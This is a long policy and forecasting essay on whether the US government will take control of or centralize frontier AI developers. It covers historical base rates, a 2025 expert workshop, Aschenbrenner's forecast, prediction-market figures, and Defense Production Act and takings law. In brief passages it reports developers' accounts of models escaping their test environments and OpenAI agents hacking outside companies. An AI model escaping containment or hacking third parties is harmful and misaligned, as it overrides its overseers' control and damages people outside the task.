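It is harder to find a past case in which the private sector led as it does in AI. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) argues that governments can no longer expect to monopolize AI because, unlike in the Manhattan Project, the main researchers, intellectual property and investment are all private. The government did take over the railroads in wartime, despite the industry's size. But it knew it needed them to move freight, and the tracks would stay in place whoever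 ran them. An AI project would depend on a few thousand specialists who could quit, and who would have to invent things that nobody has built before.

Writers who expect a national AI project still cite the atomic bomb more often than the railroads. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) calls the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons ubiquitous and notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She thinks the comparison is useful because both technologies let one person make decisions that could harm millions, but that it fails on accountability because voters choose a president and Congress can impeach one, while the heads of AI companies answer to investors and shareholders.

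Her War on the Rocks article also contrasts how the two technologies are guarded. The military keeps nuclear weapons under constant physical control so that nobody can steal them or launch them without authority, while AI companies make money by getting their models to as many users as possible. A government that wanted the same control over AI would have to restrict the business that funds its development. Gibbons instead calls for oversight and regulation of every developer, which would leave the companies private.

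Such control is even harder for AI models because they can be copied. A nuclear weapon needs a missile or an aircraft to deliver it, and export controls limit the trade in missiles (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading. This gives a government a reason to take control before release, but control is worth much less if several other developers, at home or abroad, can release something similar.

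Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, lists money first among the differences between the Manhattan Project and the AI race. He cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. The AI race is funded by private fortunes and risky debt, so an abrupt takeover could hurt investors far beyond the companies involved. In a newspaper column, Tooze also points out that research spending moved from the state to private companies after the Cold War, and that Silicon Valley's AI industry grew out of that change. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* similarly objects that the government started and oversaw the bomb project and understood exactly what science was involved. With AI, the government would be joining late and would have to learn much of the science from the companies.

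These are good reasons to reject the Manhattan Project as a template, but the comparison is still useful to a forecaster. A *Foreign Affairs* essay from September 2026, which Minval Politika summarizes, accepts that AI resembles nuclear technology in its power, its mix of civilian and military uses, and its potential to shift the balance of power between countries. Those are the features most likely to interest a government. The bomb project also shows that fear of an enemy succeeding first can start a national project, and that the government can run one through private contractors. Commercial interests were always present in the nuclear field. Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, much of which went to private contractors.

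Officials may also act on the nuclear comparison even if it is a poor one. According to Minval Politika's summary, CIA director John Ratcliffe has used it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has likened the most powerful models to nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. People who think of models that way are more likely to consider state custody. The essay warns, however, that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Developers' reports of models escaping their test environments alarmed Washington, but the escapes have not yet caused large-scale harm.

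This evidence supports a starting figure for level A, command of one developer's frontier training, that is closer to the 23 percent for past AI than to the regression tool's 59 percent. Even that figure should be used with caution, because the past cases show who first built a technology, while level A would also count a government that took command of an established developer in 2034. Level B, centralization, needs a lower figure. Consortia are frequent in the workshop's data, which suggests that governments often bring in more than one laboratory when they lead a project, but the data don't show how often the members had been leading commercial rivals.

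## Reading the forecasts already made

Forecasters who start from a base rate still have to judge how far the present differs from the past, and people who have made that judgment for AI disagree widely. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner called a government project inevitable. The participants in the 2025 workshop put the chance of one at about a third. Forecasters on the public platform Metaculus give a similar-sounding event about a one-in-nine chance. These forecasts differ partly because people disagree about the future and partly because they define the event differently.

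### How the workshop arrived at 34 percent

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* had 11 participants, out of 26 people invited from a list of 82. Six were professional forecasters and five were policy experts, whose past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies.

They used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). It is a variant of the older Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing what the others think. Under IDEA, participants don't have to reach a consensus, and the organizers average the final estimates.

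The online session lasted three hours. After some training in forecasting, each participant privately entered an estimate and the reasons for it. The participants then read one another's pseudonymous answers, looked at the data on 35 past innovations and discussed their disagreements. They could change their estimates at any stage.

The main question was whether a government-led project will build and acquire the first AIR-10. The forecasters put the chance at 28 percent and the policy experts put it at 40 percent, for an average of 34 percent. That average is made up of 14 percent for a consortium, 9 for a private contractor, 4 for a government laboratory, 4 for nationalization and 3 for legal compulsion. If there is a government-led project, they gave a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency controls it.

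Each participant also gave a 90 percent interval for the answer a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information would give. The average interval ran from 11 to 61 percent.

Neither the forecasters nor the experts clearly deserve more trust. The best forecasters have beaten subject experts on questions about the next year, but there is little evidence on how the two compare over a decade. The experts know how the government works from the inside, but this may also lead them to overrate its role. There are only five experts, so if one changed their forecast by 30 points, the group's average would shift by 6. The gap between the groups may therefore mean very little.

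### The reasons participants gave

Three participants thought a government project would become more likely if China seemed to be matching or overtaking the United States. One pointed to the government's long involvement in risky technology.

Four participants expected the government to support private companies instead of leading, because of pro-market principles or because it lacks expertise. Four said AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could organize a project. Three thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it and officials had seen its importance. One noted that AIR-10 might not attract much attention in Washington, since faster AI research is less alarming than something like a new weapon.

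The consortium ranked as the most likely form because four participants thought the government would not want to pick a winner among several strong companies. One added that a consortium might need only coordination, while most other forms would need Congress to approve enormous spending. But two participants doubted that rival companies could work together well, and one thought a consortium would be especially hard to set up quickly.

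Participants gave the more coercive forms low odds mainly for political reasons. Three said the political climate did not support nationalization, and one warned that employees might resign in protest. Five of the 11 thought legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI, because the government could use compulsion quickly. This was the most widely shared argument in favor of any form. Four thought government laboratories were too far behind in talent and computing power to build AIR-10 first.

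The discussion changed few minds. Differences in the participants' first estimates accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in their final ones. Eight of the 11 raised their estimates after seeing the historical data, though usually only slightly. Among those who said which classes influenced them, three named megaprojects, two named dual-use technologies and one named ambitious science and engineering. Megaprojects are probably a poor guide to AI, so the data may have led some participants to raise their estimates too much. The average 90 percent interval was about 50 points wide both at the start and at the end.

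### What the 34 percent leaves out

The workshop's figure is conditional on an American developer building AIR-10 by the end of 2035, and it mostly covers projects with a single company or laboratory. Only the consortium clearly pools developers, and it accounts for 14 of the 34 points.

Getting from there to centralization, or level B, takes two more estimates. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that someone in the United States builds AIR-10 by 2035, and that three-quarters of the possible consortia would include at least two leading developers. Both figures are invented. The chance of centralization by this route would then be

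0.70 × 0.14 × 0.75 = about 7 percent.

This isn't an upper limit, because the workshop's question excluded takeovers after AIR-10 and futures without AIR-10. Three participants thought a later acquisition was more likely, so these other routes could matter as much as the one the workshop asked about.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for an inevitable project

Aschenbrenner made the best-known prediction in "The Project", chapter IV of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, and insisted that he was describing what would happen, whether or not people liked it. His argument depends on five premises.

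1. AI will improve very quickly. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents will start to automate software engineering and other office work widely, and by 2030 there will be superintelligence, meaning systems much smarter than humans.
2. Superintelligence will decide military power. A lead of a few months could settle a conflict, and by the early 2030s the existing US arsenal will probably be obsolete.
3. Officials will come to believe this. A frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI companies, will help to persuade them.
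4. Private companies can't handle superintelligence. They can't keep out a determined Chinese spying effort, their chief executives should not hold that much military power, and competition could push them to ignore safety problems.
5. The government will respond by taking charge. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow for a situation that changes every week.

He imagines this as a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the large cloud providers, perhaps through defense contracts like those with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He doesn't think it requires literal nationalization. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. If officials commanded the training and got the models, this would be level B centralization.

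Even someone who finds all five premises likely has reason to doubt that the conclusion is inevitable. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 33 percent. At 95 percent each, it would be 77 percent. Dubach observes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner applies the same forecasting method to computing power, great-power competition and the difficulty of controlling AI. But trends in computing power are much easier to extrapolate than the decisions of a president and Congress.

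Events have already partly tested the third and fifth premises. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies, which gave officials a demonstration of the general kind Aschenbrenner described. Washington's main responses so far have been a voluntary accord and a task force assigned to write a report. This suggests that officials try milder measures first, and that an incident would have to do much more damage to lead to a government takeover. It doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, since the hacking caused no large-scale harm and his forecast runs until the end of 2028.

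His favorite precedent, the response to Covid, also supports his conclusion less than he thinks. In early 2020 most Americans ignored Covid, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of economic output. This shows that the government can act suddenly and on an enormous scale, but private companies still developed and made the vaccines, with public money. The atomic bomb fits his conclusion better, though by his own account more than two years passed between Einstein's 1939 letter and the start of a full-scale effort in December 1941. If AI moves as fast as he expects, a similar delay could leave the companies to build superintelligence by themselves.

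### The reply that AI is more like electricity

A critic writing the month after the essay appeared accepted that investment would grow enormously and produce AGI, and that AGI would be essential to military competition, but he denied that a national project follows from this. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, he argued, yet there was never a Manhattan Project for electricity. Armed forces also need explosives, steel, computing and the internet, and they mostly buy these from private suppliers.

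He thinks governments rarely need to control a whole industry to keep a military secret. A stealth bomber uses ordinary jet engines and electrical parts, but an enemy who buys those still can't build the bomber without its designs and engineers. The government can therefore leave the early steps of production open and guard only the last few. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state oversees an unusually large share of the work.

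The critic argued that which pattern AI follows depends on how much someone has to add to a model before it is militarily useful. The critic quoted Aschenbrenner's evidence that models were "hobbled" without extra software. On a test of real programming problems, GPT-4 solved about 2 percent by itself and 14 to 23 percent inside Devin, a product that supplied tools and a working procedure. If military AI also needs secret tools and data, the armed forces can buy a general model and keep only the additions secret. But the critic agreed that governments would fight hard to keep everyone else from having a finished model if it is more like an army that carries out any order.

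This is a good answer to the claim of inevitability, but two of its examples, the internet and computers, are weak. The workshop's organizers cite ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as a typical government-led consortium. The US government also helped create the first electronic computers, and it bought both technologies from private suppliers only later. The critic's evidence about models also dates from 2024, and agents that need no secret military component to break into companies look less like electricity than GPT-4 did.

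The critic may also be arguing against a larger project than the one Aschenbrenner predicted. His forecast requires only that the leading research teams, their computing power and their best models come under one command. It doesn't require control of every chip factory and data center, and he expected private companies to sell civilian versions of superintelligence once the first dangerous period had passed.

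In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke expect government control to tighten without a takeover. They raise a different objection to the idea of a new Manhattan Project, calling it unrealistic because the industry already has tens of thousands of participants and more than $1 trillion in private funding. An industry of that size would be hard to move to a secret site, though a few hundred researchers might fit.

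### One scenario and two executives

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, depicts the government working closely with the leading American developer by 2027. According to the workshop report's summary, the partnership gives officials control over key decisions about training and deployment. This would probably put the government at level A but not level B. A scenario describes a single path, so its details are not estimates of probability.

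Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that nationalization did not seem "super likely". He talks to senior officials and may know what they are considering, but a different answer would alarm his investors. Three months later, Alex Karp of the software company Palantir told his peers that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the AI laboratories (Fortune, 2026). Karp meant this as a warning, and people tend to exaggerate when they warn others.

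Neither man gave a number or a date. Their remarks are relevant to the workshop's result because three participants in 2025 had counted the political climate as a reason against nationalization. That reason has probably weakened, although the June 2026 debate that Fortune describes was mainly about public ownership of shares in the companies, not government control of their training. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the outcome depends on how both governments perceive the risks and on possible leaps in AI development.

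### What the forecasting platforms show

Metaculus combines probability estimates from volunteers. In late October 2026, 97 forecasters on Metaculus gave an 11 percent chance that the research group responsible for the first AGI will be part of a government project, almost the same as a year earlier. In 2025, the workshop's organizers quoted a separate figure of 13 percent for a government project developing "transformative AI".

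Anthony (2020), in *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*, asked Metaculus users for a date. In October 2025, when 89 people had answered, their central estimate was November 22, 2027. A year later it was February 19, 2028. That is more than two years before the first general AI system, which other Metaculus forecasters expect in November 2030. Yet Metaculus forecasters give a government project only an 11 percent chance of building that system first. They may expect a program that pays private companies and leaves them in charge, or a government team that starts too late to win. The questions also drew different people, who may disagree with each other.

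Another question, Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), is about something closer to a takeover. In 2025, 82 forecasters gave a 20 percent chance that the government would take control of any company or project before 2029. By June 2026, the forecast had risen to 23 percent among 111 forecasters, even though less time remained.

On Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, a similar contract pays out if the government takes "operational control" of any private AI company or project before January 1, 2030. PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* gave the contract's price as 37 percent in March 2026, and Octagon AI gave it as 40 percent in early June. But people had traded only 419 contracts, each worth at most a dollar. In April the price fell nine points and rose nine points two days later, for no apparent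 reason.

Anyone can write a question on Manifold, and its traders mostly use play money. Its question *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* resolves yes if the federal government or a state government gains dominant, though not necessarily complete, "direct managerial authority" before 2030. Traders put the probability at 21 percent on February 1, 2026, down from 37 percent in November 2024. The 21 percent figure predates the White House's interventions over model releases in June 2026.

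Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* stood at 14 percent in April 2026. Its terms are looser, since the government needs only the power to override the company's leaders on core decisions about developing or releasing models. A strong regulator might therefore count, even if the government never got a model. Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* stood at 23 percent in September 2025.

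Two Manifold questions about a "Manhattan Project" show how much the terms matter. *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* requires a project mainly about national security, with at least 200 core researchers at a secure location and a trillion dollars spent on computing power before the market closes. Traders gave it a 35 percent chance in January 2025, which looks high for such demanding terms. *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* has much looser terms. Either country could meet them by putting $10 billion into a single AI project or by nationalizing a company worth that much. In April 2026 traders gave it a 77 percent chance by 2030, but the market had almost no money in it.

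Small markets can also produce prices that make little sense together. In February 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 42 percent chance that a top American laboratory would be nationalized by 2030. They gave a 45 percent chance that the United States or Britain would nationalize any frontier laboratory by 2035, only three points more, although that question covered a second country and allowed five more years.

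Larger markets can be erratic too. According to Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence*, the odds of the US government taking a stake in OpenAI before 2027 rose from 18 to 64 percent in three days in June 2026. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* showed 40 percent for the "hard nationalization" of a frontier company in October 2025, but that figure deserves no weight because only two people were forecasting.

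### Which numbers can be compared

The table leaves out the two-person forecast and the markets on shareholdings.

| Source | Event | Condition | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | None | 2024 | "Inevitable" |
| *AI 2027* | US control of key decisions at the leading developer by 2027 | None | 2025 | No number |
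| Workshop | US-led project builds and acquires the first AIR-10 | AIR-10 first built in the US by end of 2035 | 2025 | 34% |
| Workshop | The same, through a consortium | The same | 2025 | 14% |
| Metaculus | Government project develops transformative AI | It is developed | 2025 | 13% |
| Metaculus | First AGI's research group is part of a government project | AGI is developed | October 2026 | 11% |
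| Metaculus | Launch of a Manhattan or Apollo project toward AGI | None | October 2026 | February 2028 |
| Metaculus | US control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | None | June 2026 | 23% |
| Kalshi | US operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 | None | June 2026 | 40% |
| Manifold | Government control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 | None | February 2026 | 21% |
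| Manifold | US functional control of Anthropic by end of 2027 | None | April 2026 | 14% |
| Manifold | US nationalizes a major AI organization before 2029 | None | September 2025 | 23% |
| Manifold | US or UK nationalizes any frontier laboratory by 2035 | None | February 2025 | 45% |
| Manifold | US secure AGI project with a $1 trillion outlay before 2029 | None | January 2025 | 35% |
| Manifold | US or Chinese public AI project of $10 billion or more by 2030 | None | April 2026 | 77% |
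| Altman | Nationalization | None | March 2026 | Not "super likely" |

The Metaculus and Kalshi questions about control of any AI company are the best two to compare, because they cover nearly the same event and their figures are from the same week. Kalshi's deadline is a year later. If the risk were the same in every year, Metaculus's 23 percent by the end of 2028 would grow to about 30 percent by the end of 2029, so the extra year would account for about 7 of the 17 points between the two forecasts. The Metaculus figure deserves more weight because there is so little trading on Kalshi.

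Neither figure is an estimate for level A. Taking over a small AI startup would count as a yes on both questions but would not give the government command of a frontier developer. A contract for a leading company's top model could reach level A without counting as control of the company.

The workshop's 34 percent and Metaculus's 11 percent are probably closer than they look. The workshop's figure would include a company that trains a model under a government contract. On Metaculus, that company's researchers might still count as part of a for-profit corporation, an outcome forecasters there give 87 percent. In the workshop's breakdown, the two forms that clearly put the researchers inside the government, a government laboratory and nationalization, add up to 8 percent. Adding every consortium brings the total to 22 percent. Metaculus's 11 percent falls between those totals, so much of the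 apparent disagreement could come from how people classify contractors and consortia.

The workshop's 14 percent for a consortium is the only forecast close to centralization itself. The platform questions about OpenAI, Anthropic or "any" company would each resolve yes after a single takeover. Adding the prices for OpenAI and Anthropic would not give the probability of centralization, which requires both companies, or another leading pair, to come under the same authority. Multiplying them would assume that the two takeovers are independent, but a crisis that led the government to take over one company would also make a takeover of the other more likely.

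## Checking what the law allows

Few forecasters say which law a government would use to centralize AI developers. If the developers agree, the US government mostly needs contracts and money. If they resist, a president can require them to put government orders first, divert chips from them or exclude them from government work. But no current law clearly lets a president take control of how they train AI models.

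The table gives a judgment of how far a president could use each power to reach level A (command of one developer), level B (centralization) and level C (centralization plus a ban on other private frontier training).

| Power | If the developers resist | If they consent |
|---|---|---|
| DPA Title I, priority orders | Perhaps A, or B through orders to several developers | A or B, with faster deliveries |
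| DPA Title I, allocation | No level alone, but could add the ban that turns B into C | The same |
| DPA Title III, purchases and finance | None | A or B |
| DPA Title VII, voluntary agreements | None | Helps with B by reducing antitrust risk |
| Older plant-seizure laws | Perhaps A or B, but Congress wrote them for factories | Not needed |
| Emergency economic powers | None | None |
| Export controls | None | None |
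| Secrecy orders | None | None |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | None directly, but useful as a threat | Not needed |
| New act of Congress | A, B or C, with payment to the owners | A, B or C |

### The Defense Production Act and its deadline

Most of the DPA, which dates from 1950, expires unless Congress renews it. The act is in force in early December 2026, but most of its powers run only until December 11, a date set by a stopgap spending law. Trump signed that law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* lists defense production among the authorities it extends. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the DPA's expiry from September 30 to December 11.

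Lawmakers had not agreed on a further extension when they returned to Washington on November 30, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. The White House had suggested another stopgap, which could run through March 31. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reported that Polymarket bettors put the odds of a shutdown by December 12 at 17.5 percent. One bill could prevent both a shutdown and a lapse of the DPA, though they are separate events.

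The DPA has survived many such deadlines. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, one lasting ten months from October 1990 and one in the fall of 2025. During the 2025 lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones, but they could arguably still place new orders under rated contracts they had already awarded. A few provisions never expire, including the section on voluntary agreements and one that shields companies from damages when they obey a DPA order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

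A forecast to 2035 can therefore assume that some version of the DPA will be available nearly all the time, though what it allows may change.

### Priority orders and allocation

Title I lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other work. The US-China commission wanted these "rated orders" for AI suppliers. Willfully refusing one is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, directing them to uses he chooses. Presidents have seldom used this allocation power since the Korean War.

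The government might be able to use a rated order to compel a training run. If it put a priority rating on a contract that meets the terms of level A, and the order survived in court, the developer would have to carry it out. The statute covers services as well as goods, and it applies to anyone the president finds capable of doing the work. A developer that has already adapted a model for the military would find it hard to argue that it isn't capable.

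The company would have good grounds to object, because no developer regularly sells the power to start and stop its main training run. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a rated order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform, and it may insist on its regular terms of sale.

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, works through a similar standoff. The Pentagon demands a model with its refusals removed, and the company answers that no such product exists and that officials can't say in technical terms what it would be. The engineer does not claim to offer a legal analysis. He or she expects a determined government to eventually get its way, but thinks it unclear whether the law can compel a company to make a new product, even one as simple as a ventilator. No court appears to have ruled on a rated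 order for an AI model.

Allocation is better suited to hardware, and it could create the chip monopoly that Hastings-Woodhouse suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president would first have to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced chips might well qualify. But an allocation order only redirects chips and doesn't give officials a claim on anyone's model.

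The government could also use rated orders for electricity to decide which data center gets power first. The Interior Department has just issued a rule on rated orders and allocation for energy, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). The rule largely adopts the Energy Department's existing regulations, so it is not a sign of plans for AI.

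Congress may narrow Title I. At present the president can use it whenever he thinks doing so is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A House bill, H.R. 7688, would also require a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. The new condition might not restrain a determined president much, because he declares national emergencies himself.

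### Paying companies and letting them cooperate

Title III lets the president lend to companies, guarantee their loans, buy their products, promise future purchases and pay subsidies. A developer that wanted the money could agree to the terms of level A. Similar contracts with two leading developers, under one agency, would be level B. The government could also reach either level through ordinary defense contracts. It would not have to seize anything, and a company that had signed willingly would have few grounds to sue.

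The money is harder to find. The Congressional Research Service says that Title III purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million for a single industrial shortfall require an act of Congress. The president can waive that requirement in a declared national emergency, but he can't spend money that Congress hasn't provided. The fund behind Title III may carry over only $750 million in uncommitted money each year. A project on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo would need about 200 times that much each year. The Defense Department asked for roughly $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal 2027, about a fifth of what such a project would need for a year, and planned to spend much of it on chemicals, minerals and munitions.

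H.R. 7688 would relax several of these limits, making it easier for the government to pay companies, though it would also make it harder to compel them. The bill would raise the $50 million threshold to $100 million, and at that point officials would notify Congress instead of needing a separate act. It would also raise the carryover limit to $2 billion.

Companies in a consortium also risk an antitrust suit if they are rivals planning production together. Even if the Justice Department declined to sue, states and private parties still could. Title VII lets companies enter voluntary agreements to cooperate on a defense problem under government supervision, which gives them a legal defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC chair, has to find that no less anticompetitive agreement would do.

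Trump invoked this power for munitions makers in June 2026. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that an assistant defense secretary had been working on an agreement since about September. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* also says it took nine months. Officials could move faster in a crisis, but nine months is a long time in AI, and munitions makers have far more practice than AI developers at working with the Pentagon.

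Title VII also lets the government demand information. President Biden used the DPA in 2023 to order developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. If the reporting rule were revived, officials would know what to take over, but the rule would not give them the power to do it.

### Emergency powers, export controls and secrecy

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the main emergency economic law, the president can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and then block transactions in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Foreign investors own part of OpenAI, so a creative lawyer might try to apply the law to an American developer. But blocking transactions would not give the government the developer's models or control of its staff. The law allows the president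 to confiscate property only from foreign enemies in armed conflict.

Export controls have already led Anthropic to shut down access to its top models, in June 2026. The rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. An order covering training methods could therefore force a developer to lock foreign researchers out of their own projects until it got licenses. Congress exempted export decisions from most of the usual court review, so a company would have fewer grounds to challenge them than to challenge most other agencies' decisions.

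Export control is a strong bargaining tool because a company that can't sell abroad or use part of its staff may agree to a contract it would otherwise refuse. But an export control order alone would not give officials the finished model or the power to start a training run.

Secrecy orders are a weaker tool. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can stop an inventor from publishing a patent application that might harm national security, but AI developers usually keep their best training methods as trade secrets and file no application. The government can classify information that it owns or controls, but a company's own research doesn't become classified just because it is dangerous. Congress made an exception for nuclear weapons data in the Atomic Energy Act, and would have to make another for AI.

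### Seizing companies without a statute

President Truman's seizure of the steel mills led to the leading precedent on presidents who go further than Congress has allowed. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and a steel strike about to begin, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that Truman had no power to do it. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's authority has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

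Courts have since relied mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress wants:

1. The president acts with Congress's authorization. His power is at its greatest, and a challenger will usually lose. A proper rated order for computing power belongs here.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome depends on events more than on legal theory. A novel order to let officials supervise a training run might belong here.
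3. The president acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. He can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus whatever Congress has over the subject, and will usually lose.

The history of the DPA makes an outright seizure more likely to fall into Jackson's third category. Title II of the original law let the president requisition property. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let it expire in 1953, along with the powers to set prices and wages and to settle labor disputes. In *Youngstown*, several justices counted it against Truman that Congress had considered a general seizure power in 1947 and decided not to grant it. A president who seized a developer today would face a similar argument, though a government lawyer could answer that letting a power lapse is different from forbidding it.

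Two older laws, however, are a reason not to put the chance of a lawful seizure at zero. Section 18 of the 1948 draft law, still in force, lets the president order military goods and take over a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. Congress must have authorized the goods exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic program, which hardly describes a model with millions of civilian users. Another statute covers plants that make arms or military supplies, or could readily do so, "in time of war or when war is imminent". A president could cite the fighting with Iran, but would then have to persuade judges that a training run is a kind of manufacturing and that model weights are military supplies.

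### What the government owes owners, and what it can't take

If Congress has authorized a seizure, the owners usually can't stop it, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. That generally means the property's market value at the time of the taking, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The government can take the property first and settle the price later. Owners who think the payment is too low can sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

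The rule covers more than buildings and chips. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so a developer could demand payment for its training methods. The government must also pay for temporary control. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in 1949 the Court held that the government owed the owner both rent and compensation for customers lost during the takeover. A developer that spent two years working only for the Pentagon could make the same claim for a much larger sum.

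The rule doesn't apply to staff, because the government can't buy people. The priority power in Title I expressly excludes employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude. An engineer whose company has to fill a rated order can still resign. California, where most of the leading developers are, voids nearly all noncompete agreements. jhallard adds that many of the most important researchers are already rich and care more about the mission than about another million dollars.

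Congress could in theory draft AI researchers, since the Supreme Court upheld military conscription in 1918. It would have to pass a new law, because the power to induct people expired in 1973. Drafted researchers would have to report for work, but they might not produce good ideas.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought Anthropic over the terms for using its Claude models. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department demanded "all lawful use".

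jhallard recounts that when Anthropic held out, the department threatened to use the DPA to force the company to change its terms. It didn't carry out the threat. On February 27, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On March 3, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in the department's work.

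The threat of a DPA order is hard to reconcile with the designation, because the order would have implied that national defense needed Claude, while the designation implied that Claude was a danger to be removed.

The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts. One statute, Section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California set aside the designation under that statute. She found that the statute does not cover a company that openly enforces limits in its contract. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government wanted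 "to make a public example out of Anthropic", in words quoted by Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted 2 to 1 to uphold the designation under this law. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude, as the law uses the term, by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive didn't matter.

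According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. On speech, he wrote that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. On due process, he found that the department had promptly told the company what it was doing and why, and had let it contest the decision. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

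The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that a permanent injunction from California remains in place, while the FASCSA order still binds defense contractors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote on November 13 that Anthropic has challenged the D.C. Circuit's decision. The Pentagon can keep excluding Claude unless that challenge succeeds.

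Neither court decided whether the government can compel a developer to train a model. The D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon refuse a product as a customer, which is a much older and less controversial power than forcing someone to make one. The designation moved the Pentagon further from level A, because the Pentagon gave up a model it had been using and Anthropic continued to choose its own training runs.

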